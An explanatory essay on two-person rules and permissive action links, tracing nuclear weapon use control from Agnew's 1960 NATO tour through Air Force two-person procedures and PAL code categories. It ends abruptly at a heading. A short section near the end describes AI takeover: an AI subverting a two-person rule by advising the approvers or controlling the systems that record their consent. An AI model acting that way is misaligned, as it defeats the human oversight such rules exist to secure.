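# Two-person rules and permissive action links: requiring several parties' consent to prevent one actor from seizing control

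## Why one person should not be able to act alone

Multi-party authorization requires two or more separate parties to consent before an action can go ahead. Its best-known uses protect nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, at least two qualified people must be present during a critical task, each able to stop the other. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code held by someone elsewhere. Computer operators and AI companies use the same principle to protect valuable systems. It is also relevant to a newer concern, that an AI system, or a few people using one, might seize control of armed forces or essential infrastructure.

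### The aircraft on alert

In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to put allied strike aircraft on Quick Reaction Alert, which meant that other countries' planes would stand ready for take-off with complete American nuclear weapons aboard. Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters in the US Congress, went to see the arrangements at more than fifteen weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them, and a later letter from the committee names him as one of its consultants.

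Agnew described one of the stops in a 2005 interview with the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. Four aircraft carrying American bombs stood on the runway on five minutes' notice, with preplanned targets. The only American guard was a soldier of eighteen or nineteen with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs, according to what Agnew told a documentary maker (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). Agnew remembered Iron Crosses on the planes, which places the scene in West Germany.

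These are memories from decades later, and retellings differ over what the sentry replied, but the substance is better supported. In February 1961 the subcommittee's chairman, Chet Holifield, wrote to President Kennedy about the danger of unauthorized use under what he called a "fictional" system of custody. US law forbade any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon, and on paper none did, but the sentry had hardly any means of preventing a take-off that he had the right to refuse. Agnew came home and proposed putting an electronic lock inside the bomb, an idea that became the permissive action link.

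### Always and never

The aircraft stood armed because a nuclear force that needs hours to get ready may not survive a surprise attack, and an enemy who knows this has less to fear from it. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, treat it as a dilemma because many measures that serve one requirement create risks for the other.

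A safeguard against unauthorized use adds a condition that someone must meet before the weapon will work. Each added condition can also block a valid order, for example if the second officer is dead or the code does not arrive.

In the early nuclear years, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept custody of many American nuclear weapons, or of the capsules of nuclear material that made them work. The armed forces could not use those weapons until the Commission handed over the weapon or its capsule, which was a crude form of multi-party authorization. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in authorizing the handover. In April 1956 Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained that if crews loaded one of the most powerful bombs before the president approved its transfer, they would have to unload it again to fit the capsule. President Eisenhower approved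 an automatic transfer for emergencies that month. From February 1957 military officers acted as the Commission's custodians wherever those bombs were dispersed, so the civilian check on them there existed only on paper.

Feaver and Geers count civilian control as a further demand on the system, alongside the requirements that weapons always work when authorized and never be used otherwise. The dispute over custody of the weapons shows how civilian control can conflict with readiness.

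The officers raised the same objection to Agnew's lock, asking what would happen if the code never came. By his own account, he answered, "That's the point. You're not supposed to go unless you get the code." He saw no difference between a crew waiting for a code and a crew waiting for an order. His reply is good as long as the code and the order come from the same place at the same time. It is weaker if the order has already gone out, or a commander has received authority in advance, and the enemy then cuts communications with whoever holds the code.

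From the late 1950s, US presidents gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, a practice called pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out that it could work only if the commander already held everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, so the weapons could not depend on a lock controlled from Washington. Pre-delegation strengthened the assurance that weapons would always be usable when needed, but it weakened the assurance that they would never be used without authorization, and it relied on the commander's integrity.

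Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, told Burr that control of the most destructive forces had leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War and since. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more forgiving. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reprints a 1993 passage in which Sagan argues that political leaders had asked the impossible of the military commands. He judged that the commands did worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

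### Unauthorized use, and by whom

Unauthorized use means arming, launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a valid order from someone entitled to give it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) similarly requires positive measures against deliberate prearming, launching or releasing "except when directed by competent authority". The test is whether there was a valid order, so it covers people with very different levels of access to the weapon.

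A thief is not authorized to be near the weapon and must get past fences and guards. An ally may be authorized, as the German pilots were, because their air force was supposed to deliver the bombs. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, and a junior one might be a guard or a technician. Agnew had this person in mind when he said that the leader of India or Pakistan has a bomb but does not physically hold it, because "Some sergeant has it."

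A commander is a harder case because subordinates expect to obey him and may be unable to tell that he has exceeded his authority. Feaver and Geers recount that General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. LeMay believed he had the authority to act if Washington were gone, but striking first on his own reading of the evidence would have gone well beyond that.

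The definition of unauthorized use fits a head of state badly. According to Wellerstein (2020), practically every nuclear-armed state gives one person, the head of state, the authority to order nuclear use. That person's order is authorized almost by definition, however reckless it may be, and a system that works perfectly will carry it out. Calling the order unauthorized makes sense only where a law or rule requires someone else to consent to it.

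A safeguard that helps against one of these actors can be useless or even harmful against another. Agnew asked a Pakistani brigadier how his country controlled its weapons, and the brigadier answered that it kept the warheads apart from the missiles. This slows down a hasty launch, but Agnew disliked it because a thief can carry away a warhead that isn't attached to a missile.

### Accidents and adversaries

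Some devices inside a nuclear weapon prevent accidents, and others resist a person trying to use the weapon without permission. These are different engineering problems, although the US military groups safety, security and control under the term "nuclear surety", and its definition of safety lists unauthorized actions alongside errors and acts of nature.

A stronglink is a safety device that works as an electrical gate. It opens only on receiving one particular pattern of long and short pulses, which designers choose so that lightning or static electricity will not produce it by chance. A weaklink is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails early in a fire or a crash, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the stronglink could give way. Engineers can quantify this kind of safety. Before a weapon has received its enabling signals, the Department of Defense's handbook allows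 at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. For this purpose, a nuclear detonation is any nuclear release of energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT.

Nobody can offer a figure like that for an adversary, who, unlike lightning, can study the design and wait for a night when the guard is short-handed. Security devices therefore have a more modest aim, and the 1996 Department of Defense manual refers to measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay is useful because it gives security forces time to recover the weapon. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, about a documentary from the laboratory that developed PALs, describes them as a barrier against someone who already has a weapon.

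Multi-party rules are mainly a security measure, but they also catch mistakes, because a colleague who can spot sabotage can usually spot a wrongly connected cable.

### Three ways to require a second party

In the most familiar form, joint presence, two people must be in the same place and each must be able to stop the other. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the US Air Force's purpose for the rule, which is to keep a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure on a weapon or a critical part. Sometimes the building's layout enforces the rule, as in missile silos where two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. Elsewhere the rule depends on the people. US rules require both to have passed a reliability screening and to know the task well enough to recognize a wrong step, since someone who cannot tell arming from maintenance adds no protection.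 The weakness of joint presence is that two people in the same room can persuade or threaten each other.

Split knowledge divides a code or combination so that no one person knows all of it. Early locks on American weapons in Europe worked this way, with two custodians each holding half of the code. This protection does not require the second person to watch the first, because someone who learns only one half, whether by bribery or by accident, still cannot open the lock. It ends once anyone has seen the whole code.

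In the remaining form, the people with the weapon cannot use it until a distant party sends them a code. PALs work this way, and the Department of Defense's handbook describes related arrangements for strategic forces, in which missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside. This stops even a crew that unanimously agrees to launch, which joint presence alone cannot do. It also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because an authorized launch now depends on a message getting through.

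Real systems combine these forms. The members of a land-based missile crew must be present together, and they must also wait for an outside code. More elaborate schemes let any k of n designated parties approve an action together, so one absent member does not block it.

### The code and the order

A crew may receive an enabling code, which makes an action physically possible, and an authorization, which is the order permitting it. Someone can have the code without the order, or the order without the code. The German pilots on alert had no order, but they also needed no code, and Agnew wanted to close the gap that let them act without permission.

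In everyday language, people confuse the codes that verify an order with the codes that unlock weapons. Agnew called his lock "the president's little black box", but the codes a US president carries prove that the order comes from the president and do not unlock weapons. Official texts can be imprecise too. The Pentagon handbook uses "authorization code" for what the crews receive from outside.

A lock on a weapon and a rule requiring two parties' consent are separate safeguards. With a lock but no such rule, whoever controls the codes can act alone. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual describes how NATO was to release American weapons to allied forces. Authority for the mission went from NATO commanders to the allied unit that would deliver the weapon, while authority to hand the weapon over went from US commanders to the American unit guarding it. The guards could transfer the weapon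 only after a valid order had arrived by both routes. This two-party rule for authorization would exist even if the weapon had no lock.

### From insiders to AI systems

These safeguards were meant from the start to stop rogue insiders, the kind of actor for which there is a long record. A rogue insider is one person who can be in only one place at a time and needs help from others, who may refuse.

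This principle is harder to uphold when a small group can use AI. Anyone who wanted to take over a state has needed the cooperation of many soldiers, clerks and technicians, each of whom could informally veto the attempt by refusing to help. If AI systems do that work instead, that check disappears unless someone has written it into the rules.

The hardest case is an AI acting on its own. AI takeover means an AI system gaining control of decisive institutions or forces against the will of the people entitled to control them. Such a system might request approval while also advising the people who give it or running the computers that record their consent. The AI may then be counted as two separate parties under a two-person rule.

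## How the two-person rule works at a missile base, on a submarine and in a weapons store

The US Air Force has detailed rules for what counts as two parties. Most of them are in chapter 5 of *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction amended in 2022 that covers missiles, aircraft and the buildings where the service stores and repairs weapons. The Air Force calls the two-person rule the two-person concept. The concept's stated aim is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for a lone person to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, which is a part that could contribute to an unauthorized launch if someone tampered with it.

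Wellerstein (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, quotes a stronger aim from the 2013 version, which was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, because in much of this work the second person can only watch and intervene.

### Who counts as a second person

A team consists of at least two people authorized by the commander. Each must be certified as reliable, be trained in nuclear surety, know the surety requirements of the task and be assigned to it. Each must also be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure, because someone who cannot follow the work adds no protection.

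The training ends in a closed-book test of at least twenty questions with a pass mark of 80 percent, and everyone repeats it every fifteen months. Anyone who fails must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work. Team members who see something wrong must stop it immediately and report it. They remain responsible until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

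Two-person teams work in a no-lone zone, where nobody may be alone because one person there could tamper with a weapon or a critical part. Signs mark the zone only at its inner entrances. The Air Force forbids outside signs that would identify a building or aircraft as needing two people.

An entry controller decides who may enter the zone and cannot form a two-person team with anyone inside it. The Air Force doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a controller busy at the entrance cannot follow what a technician is doing further in. If the controller counted as the second person, the technician would in practice be working alone.

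Someone who does not qualify for a team, such as an outside electrician, may enter to do a specific job if a full two-person team escorts them, so a small repair can require three people. The escorts must understand the work well enough to catch a wrong step.

At allied bases, foreign nationals may join a team if their country runs an equivalent reliability program. If the allied pilot vouches for those entering, an American custodian must also be present until an authorized release. Harold Agnew saw much the same arrangement in 1960, before the bombs had locks.

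### Violations and permitted exceptions

A person violates the two-person rule if they are alone in a no-lone zone and have the opportunity to interfere with a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if they touch nothing. The U.S. Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to interfere. Anyone who detects a violation must report it.

Under this definition, a technician left alone beside an exposed component for long enough to tamper with it violates the rule, even if he only does paperwork. But a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as nobody can reach anything important from there and the rest of the team knows where he is. Two colleagues may also lose sight of each other briefly when constant observation would be dangerous or physically impossible.

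The Air Force allows departures from the rule when the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorize them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises do not count as emergencies, and the unit has to report what happened.

Some rules hold even in an emergency or in wartime. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbids anyone to fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. It also forbids Americans to give custody of a weapon to allied forces before a valid order permits the transfer.

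### Seals and locked stores

Two people cannot watch every switch and panel all the time, so the Air Force puts seals on many of them. One type is a soft material that a crimping tool stamps with a distinctive mark. Another locks permanently and carries a unique number. Both are attached with wire, so they would hardly slow anyone down, but a broken or altered seal is evidence that someone may have had access to the switch or panel.

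Only a two-person team may install a seal or verify that it is intact. Other people store and account for the unused seals and the stamping dies, so the installers do not control the supply. The seals on missile crews' launch equipment are inspected at every crew change, and at least once a day if the crew stays on. An intact seal takes the place of continuous control by two people, so if the seals on a piece of equipment are broken or in doubt, two people must keep continuous control of it until the seals are sound again, while the unit investigates.

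In a weapons store, locks can replace continuous observation. One approved method is to keep critical components in a reinforced concrete vault or container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance has either two padlocks that nobody can open alone or a single lock that needs two separate combinations, so the second person is needed to open the door as well as to observe. Alarms alert a distant post that is always staffed.

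### Screening the people

A second person offers little protection if they are likely to collude with the first. The Personnel Reliability Assurance Program is meant to reduce that risk. It has one branch for security forces and another for everyone else, and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) describes how the second works.

Candidates undergo a security investigation, and officials review their personnel files and medical records. The certifying official then interviews each candidate in person. This official must judge the candidate's technical competence, emotional stability, integrity and allegiance to the United States, and whether they have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty."

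The screening continues for as long as people do the work. Service members take a drug test every calendar year, and people in certain command and control posts can face random polygraph examinations. Everyone must disclose anything that might impair their own reliability, including medical treatment away from the base, and must report similar concerns about colleagues. Failing to do so may cast doubt on their own reliability. Members who could not be evaluated for more than 60 days, for instance because they were deployed, go through another records check and an interview before resuming nuclear duties.

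An official can suspend a member for three months at first and for up to a year in all. If the problem still affects the member's reliability, the Air Force withdraws the certification. It does not regard withdrawal as a punishment, which matters because the program depends on members volunteering information about their own problems.

If a unit needs someone in a critical post before the required investigation is complete, the official can grant an interim certification. At least one member of each two-person team must still have passed the full process. An interim-certified pilot may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because no fully certified person can be aboard.

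The program also screens for willingness to launch on a valid order. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about its missile force, it weeds out both people who might try to launch without the president's order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. It therefore serves both halves of the always/never rule. A second officer screened this way is supposed to catch a false order or a rogue colleague, but not to refuse a genuine order for being unwise.

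### Maintenance at a launch control center

The U.S. Air Force normally requires two qualified people to watch the entrance to a launch control center, the underground capsule from which a crew controls its missiles. If a maintenance team is working there and has removed all the critical components, the Air Force allows one qualified person to watch the entrance, under strict conditions.

The entrance has two combination locks. In one version of the procedure, the person watching knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other until the maintenance is over. Nobody may know both at any point.

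The maintenance team also closes the door with a numbered wire seal. Team members check the seal's number with someone off the site, such as the unit that handles the codes, when they fit it and again when they deliberately break it. They receive their seals daily and may not keep unused ones at the site.

The locks keep the watcher and the maintenance team from entering without each other. If someone gets in anyway, the seal should show it. The off-site record keeps part of the evidence out of the control of everyone present, so the procedure does not depend entirely on their honesty.

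In the other version, the person watching knows neither combination. The maintenance team splits them among its own members, and the no-lone zone extends as far as the watched door. Any departure from either version's conditions violates the two-person rule.

Both versions withhold something the first person needs, instead of relying on a second person to watch. This is usually more dependable, because an observer can be tired, distracted or too polite to challenge a colleague, while a person with only half of the combinations cannot open the door even if nobody else is paying attention.

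### A launch order reaches a Minuteman crew

The Minuteman III is the US nuclear force's land-based missile. One of its bases, F. E. Warren in Wyoming, has 150 missile silos and 15 launch control centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. A crew of two runs each center.

Both officers must be certified and on duty at the same time, though one may sleep. But the U.S. Air Force requires both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act at more sensitive moments, such as when the materials for checking an order are out of their locked container or the blast door is not secured.

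If a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before they start to enable or launch a missile. Enabling comes first, requires codes from outside the crew, and makes the missile ready to respond to a launch command. Christopher Picinni, a code controller whom Wiese interviewed, compared it to cocking a single-action pistol.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how crews would have carried out the next step at Delta One, a former control center that is now part of a historic site. The two officers would unlock a small red safe, each take a key and go to their separate consoles. They had to turn the keys at the same time, and the switches were twelve feet apart, so one person could not turn both. According to Wiese, the crew for the current missile must turn a key and three additional switches simultaneously.

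All this produces only one launch vote. The crew can send it to any number of missiles in its squadron, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Silent Sentinels*, but a launch requires two different votes, and one crew cannot cast both. The second normally comes from a crew in another center, and at Delta One it could also have come from an airborne command post. If both votes come from ground crews, at least four officers in two places have to act, because one officer cannot physically cast a vote alone.

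Other crews can also block a launch. At least two centers in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each operational silo and inhibit it, which means sending a command that blocks a launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized enabling or launch command must start to inhibit it immediately.

The Air Force also sets the one-vote timer to at least thirty minutes, so that the other centers have time to recognize a single launch command and inhibit it. This delay suggests that the system does not simply discard a lone vote, probably because of the "always" requirement, since an attack might leave only one center able to carry out a valid order. That center would still need the enabling codes.

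The two-vote rule requires a second crew's consent, so that crew protects the missile by doing nothing. The inhibit command instead lets other crews object, which helps only if they are watching. That is why the Air Force requires at least two centers to be able to monitor each silo.

Picinni told Wiese that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, so a single crew that refuses a valid order cannot block it permanently.

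The rules change if only one center can still monitor and inhibit a group of missiles. In normal times, the affected silos must be made safe or the remaining crew must give up its ability to launch, keeping only the code for inhibiting. Both officers then have to stay awake. At advanced states of readiness, the crew may keep its launch codes, and the Air Force wants a second crew to join it as soon as the situation permits. The four officers share one capsule, and both crews must authenticate an order before acting on it. The second crew restores the number of people, but two crews in one room can influence each other more easily than crews at separate sites.

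Even a properly formed team does not have access to everything. No individual, code courier team or installation team may have a combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The Air Force uses split knowledge for information and a similar practice, split handling, for equipment. Under both, neither an individual nor a two-person team may have the whole, which protects against two people conspiring.

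Before certain electronic launch tests, a two-person team inspects the test silo to confirm that the missile is disconnected and safe. Neither inspector may have belonged to the maintenance team that did the preparation. Someone seeing the work for the first time is more likely to notice a mistake than someone who helped to make it.

### On a submarine

On a ballistic missile submarine, everyone who would have to cooperate in a launch lives in the same hull under the same captain, and no neighboring crew can cast a second vote or inhibit the missiles. For *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, Sagalyn (2015) watched an abbreviated drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania, which could carry up to 24 missiles.

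For many years US missile submarines had no permissive action link or equivalent lock. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the submarine force successfully argued that its boats did not need one because a launch was so complex and involved so many people. This is a good argument when the threat is one rogue officer, who could not do everyone else's job. It is weaker when the threat is a captain whom the crew trusts, because many of the sailors in the procedure carry out a task when told to and have no independent way of knowing whether a valid order has reached the ship.

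In 1992 a government review, the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission, recommended a device that would make the crew dependent on a message from outside. The Navy had fully introduced the new system by October 1, 1997.

In outline, a submarine launch now begins with officers authenticating the order. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, must agree that it is valid. The captain also needs a key from a safe that nobody aboard can open until the combination arrives with the order. The captain uses that key to give permission to fire, and another officer, responsible for the weapons, operates the trigger.

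Requiring the officers to agree protects against a mistake or a rogue individual on board. The outside combination also protects against the whole crew acting together, because they cannot get the missing key without it. The Navy must therefore be able to get a message to a submerged submarine during a nuclear war, but the older arrangement already required this for the order itself.

### Studies of unauthorized launch

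The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) requires specialists to look for ways around the service's own safeguards. The specialists consider what one or more people could do, secretly or openly, with or without authorized access. They begin while engineers are still designing or modifying a system, to find weaknesses before production. Companies that build the system, or supply parts of it that the study covers, may not carry out the study.

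For each scenario, the team assesses whether it is technically feasible and whether someone could carry it out without anyone intervening. A second program, called threat mitigation, compares possible remedies by cost and how much they reduce the risk. The results can lead to new equipment, procedures or safety rules.

The Air Force acknowledges that completely mitigating a threat is "rarely feasible or economically reasonable", and its program managers choose among partial remedies. The reports are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

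Anyone with access to these reports, including civilians and contractors, is permanently ineligible for a two-person team that operates, controls or maintains an assembled nuclear weapon system. People must accept this in writing before they get access, and they may decline without harm to their careers. Those who accept can still supervise team members but cannot take a team member's place. The Air Force is again splitting knowledge, by keeping people who have studied a system's weaknesses away from the hands-on work.

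When anyone from outside the crew enters a Minuteman launch control center, both crew members normally have to be awake. The U.S. Air Force makes an exception for certain commanders who come alone and meet its other conditions, but not for those who have had access to the studies of unauthorized launch.

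## How permissive action links lock a weapon with a code held elsewhere

A Minuteman crew cannot enable its missiles without codes from outside. A permissive action link builds the same kind of requirement into the weapon, so the weapon still needs a code if an ally, a thief or a mutinous unit takes it.

### From a safety switch to a lock

The PAL grew out of a safety device. Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had developed sensors that kept a warhead from arming until it had undergone a motion specific to its delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. These sensors didn't work for nuclear demolition charges, which soldiers placed by hand. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, credits Sandia engineer Don Wilkes with inventing an alternative, a small electromechanical switch that could fit inside the weapon's case and close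 only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside.

Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades but did not take part in this work, and his account relies on documents and on colleagues who did. Two of them, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, told Harold Agnew about new safety components at a routine briefing in 1960. On his tour of the NATO bases that December, Agnew realized that the coded switch could let the United States control the use of a bomb that an ally was already carrying.

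The committee also questioned whether the United States had "lost possession" of the weapons on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive document collection. Losing possession would have violated American law. A lock would make American consent necessary for using the weapons, though it would not settle who possessed them.

In 1961 three secret committees studied the problem for the Pentagon. Some of their studies recommended no hardware because the members thought guards and procedures were enough. The group under Earl Partridge, a retired general, found the safeguards on American-controlled weapons adequate. It wanted more protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, according to the summary that OpEdNews reposted.

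In October 1961 the weapons laboratories went further and issued a joint report that recommended both a two-person rule and coded controls. Marvin Gustavson of the Livermore laboratory had written a section promoting what Stevens, who was coordinating the text for Sandia, calls an extreme version of the PAL. Stevens tried to get the section removed. Gustavson replied that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if anyone toned the section down further, and the report kept a recommendation to investigate ways of making weapons more tamper-resistant.

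The engineers originally called the device a "prescribed" action link, but the armed services insisted on "permissive", which sounds less like an order from civilians. Bellovin gives the original word as "prohibited", but Stevens, who had spoken to the people involved, is probably right that it was "prescribed".

### Kennedy's order

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the options in May 1962. His memorandum is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160).

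Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, in order of difficulty:

1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought that existing measures already gave some protection against a lone psychotic, but that full protection against seizure would have to wait until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock. He said the available equipment left "something to be desired", but he believed it would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter military units from acting without permission.

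The narrowest program covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, normally four aircraft per squadron. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that it could finish this program by June 1963. The widest program covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands for American and allied forces, including weapons based in Britain and weapons for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

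On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the widest program, which included American units as well as allied ones. Agnew's trip had drawn attention to foreign pilots, and locks on allied weapons alone would have addressed that concern. Including American units also guarded against an American officer who might act without orders, which helps to explain why the armed services took offense.

The crash program relied partly on improvised measures. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to get the electromechanical lock. Engineers could not easily fit it to some bombs, so they would use a mechanical combination lock on those until something better was ready. For short-range missiles and an artillery shell, the plan was to keep a part needed for arming in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, which was particularly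 hard to fit with a lock because it was so small.

NSAM 160 made distant control possible, but how much there would be depended on later decisions about who held the codes. Wiesner wrote reassuringly that any level of command could have them, including the American custodian standing beside the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready for use as before. But keeping the code with the custodian makes the lock's protection much weaker. The lock still stops an allied pilot from leaving without the custodian's consent, but it doesn't require the custodian to get anyone else's.

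### Resistance from the armed services

In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the project priority over other work. This helped production but did not make the locks popular with the people who had to use them.

According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, officers opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the country could not trust its own military and feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. Bellovin is a computer scientist who became interested in PALs as a problem in cryptography. He has never held a security clearance, so he relies on published and declassified material.

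The complaint about reliability had some basis, because the batteries and their chargers gave trouble in service. Wiesner had expected no loss of reliability because the device was simple. Two Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, went to Europe to help the units and suggest design changes. According to Stevens, their presence reduced some of the "extreme resentment", though part of the military continued to believe that civilians had foisted unreliable equipment on them. Stevens himself clashed with serving and retired officers over the issue.

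According to Bellovin, the generals came to support PALs because the locks let them spread tactical weapons out near the front. Weapons kept in a few heavily guarded depots are easy to destroy in a surprise attack. Dispersed weapons are harder to destroy but easier to capture, and before PALs the Soviet army might have used any it captured. With PALs installed, commanders could disperse their weapons and still expect to control them. PALs therefore served the "always" requirement as well as the "never" one, since more weapons would survive an attack and be usable on a valid order.

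### How the lock works

Agnew's proposal, sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1961, contains the clearest public description of the basic design. Engineers would place a small coded receiver somewhere hard to reach inside the weapon and connect it by cable to a socket the crew could reach. Until the right signal arrived through the socket, a switch in the receiver would keep critical arming circuits open, so no current could flow through them and the weapon could not arm.

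Bellovin concludes from this that computer security designers should find the one path that every use must take and block it. Locking the control panel would do little good if the weapon could also arm by another route.

PALs resemble stronglinks, the switches that guard against accidents, because both need a particular signal to operate. Stevens explains why Sandia insisted on separate hardware and design teams for the two. A stronglink should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. A PAL should unlock soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew has time to get ready. If one switch did both jobs, unlocking a weapon early would also remove its protection against accidents.

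Later PALs also limit the number of wrong guesses. If there are *N* equally likely codes and the lock allows *t* different guesses, someone guessing blindly has a *t*/*N* chance of opening it. If the limit were five guesses, for example, the chance would be 1 in 2,000 for a four-digit code, 1 in 200,000 for a six-digit code and 1 in 200 billion for a twelve-digit code. With this limit, a code short enough for a crew to enter under pressure can still give useful protection.

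Sources differ over what happens after someone enters too many wrong codes. Bellovin reports that the weapon permanently disables itself. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes a lockout, which on one type lasts until someone resets the lock. The two sources may be describing different models.

Some weapons, but not all, also have defenses against a person who tries to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. The Department of Defense describes an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A separate command disablement system makes the warhead inoperable without violence, but a person has to trigger it. A crew about to lose a weapon could use command disablement, while active protection works even if the crew is dead or has joined the other side.

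### What is documented and what is inferred

These outlines come from official or declassified sources. Almost everything about the inside of a modern PAL is guesswork. Bellovin labels his own ideas as hypotheses and says he ended his research still knowing nothing definite about how PALs work. One hypothesis is that early locks used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and later models used a microprocessor. Another is that the weapon stores some of its operating instructions in encrypted form, so that without the code it lacks information it needs to work.

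Bellovin also investigated a claim about the history of cryptography. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said at an event for the retirement of Gus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, that NSAM 160 was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Public-key methods include the digital signature, which lets anyone check who sent a message without being able to forge the signature. Simmons agreed with the claim, but when Bellovin and a colleague, Matt Blaze, obtained the memorandum, they found nothing in it about cryptography.

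Bellovin suggests that the agency invented digital signatures because it needed to prove where an arming code came from. This is plausible, but the evidence is one retired official's remark and another's agreement. Bellovin found no sign that the locks in service use public-key methods, and their codes are too short for any such method that he knew of. Someone built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

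The secrecy is deliberate and ongoing. The US Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets special rules for who may see, store, send or destroy such information. Outsiders can therefore check the principle of the PAL but not how well any particular model implements it.

### From combination locks to CAT F

The military sorts PALs into categories, usually abbreviated CAT. The table below combines the Nuclear Weapon Archive's list, a secondary source, with *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified US Department of State document that covers the types then in use.

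| Type | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Five digits in the 1975 document | A physical barrier to using the weapon as intended |
| CAT A | One four-digit code | An electromechanical switch in place of a mechanical lock |
| CAT B | One four-digit code | Operation from an aircraft cockpit; later versions limit wrong tries |
| CAT C | One six-digit code | A longer code, with limited tries |
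| CAT D | Several six-digit codes | Selective unlocking, with limited tries |
| CAT F | Several twelve-digit codes | A much longer code, with limited tries |

Neither source lists a CAT E.

Crews had to unlock a CAT A device on the ground, before committing the weapon to its target. With CAT B and a controller in the cockpit, an aircraft could take off to escape an attack with its bombs still locked, and its crew could receive the code in flight. The change to CAT B removed some of the pressure to release codes early in a crisis.

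CAT D let commanders unlock a whole group of weapons or just part of it with a single transmission. In 1975 each CAT D switch accepted six different codes, any one of which would allow arming. Officials could give every weapon in the group one common code and give each weapon other codes that only some of the group shared. According to Bellovin, recent PALs also accept codes for other purposes, such as testing, disarming the weapon or changing the codes.

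*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a student paper compiled from published sources, lists the features of thirteen American warhead types at about that date. The three bombs for fighter-bombers had CAT F. The bombs for long-range bombers and the warheads for cruise missiles had CAT D. Elliott could not find the arrangement for any of the five ballistic missile warheads. If the list is right, the bombs with the longest codes were the kind the United States stations in Europe for allied aircraft, which fits the purpose Agnew had in mind.

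### Who holds the codes

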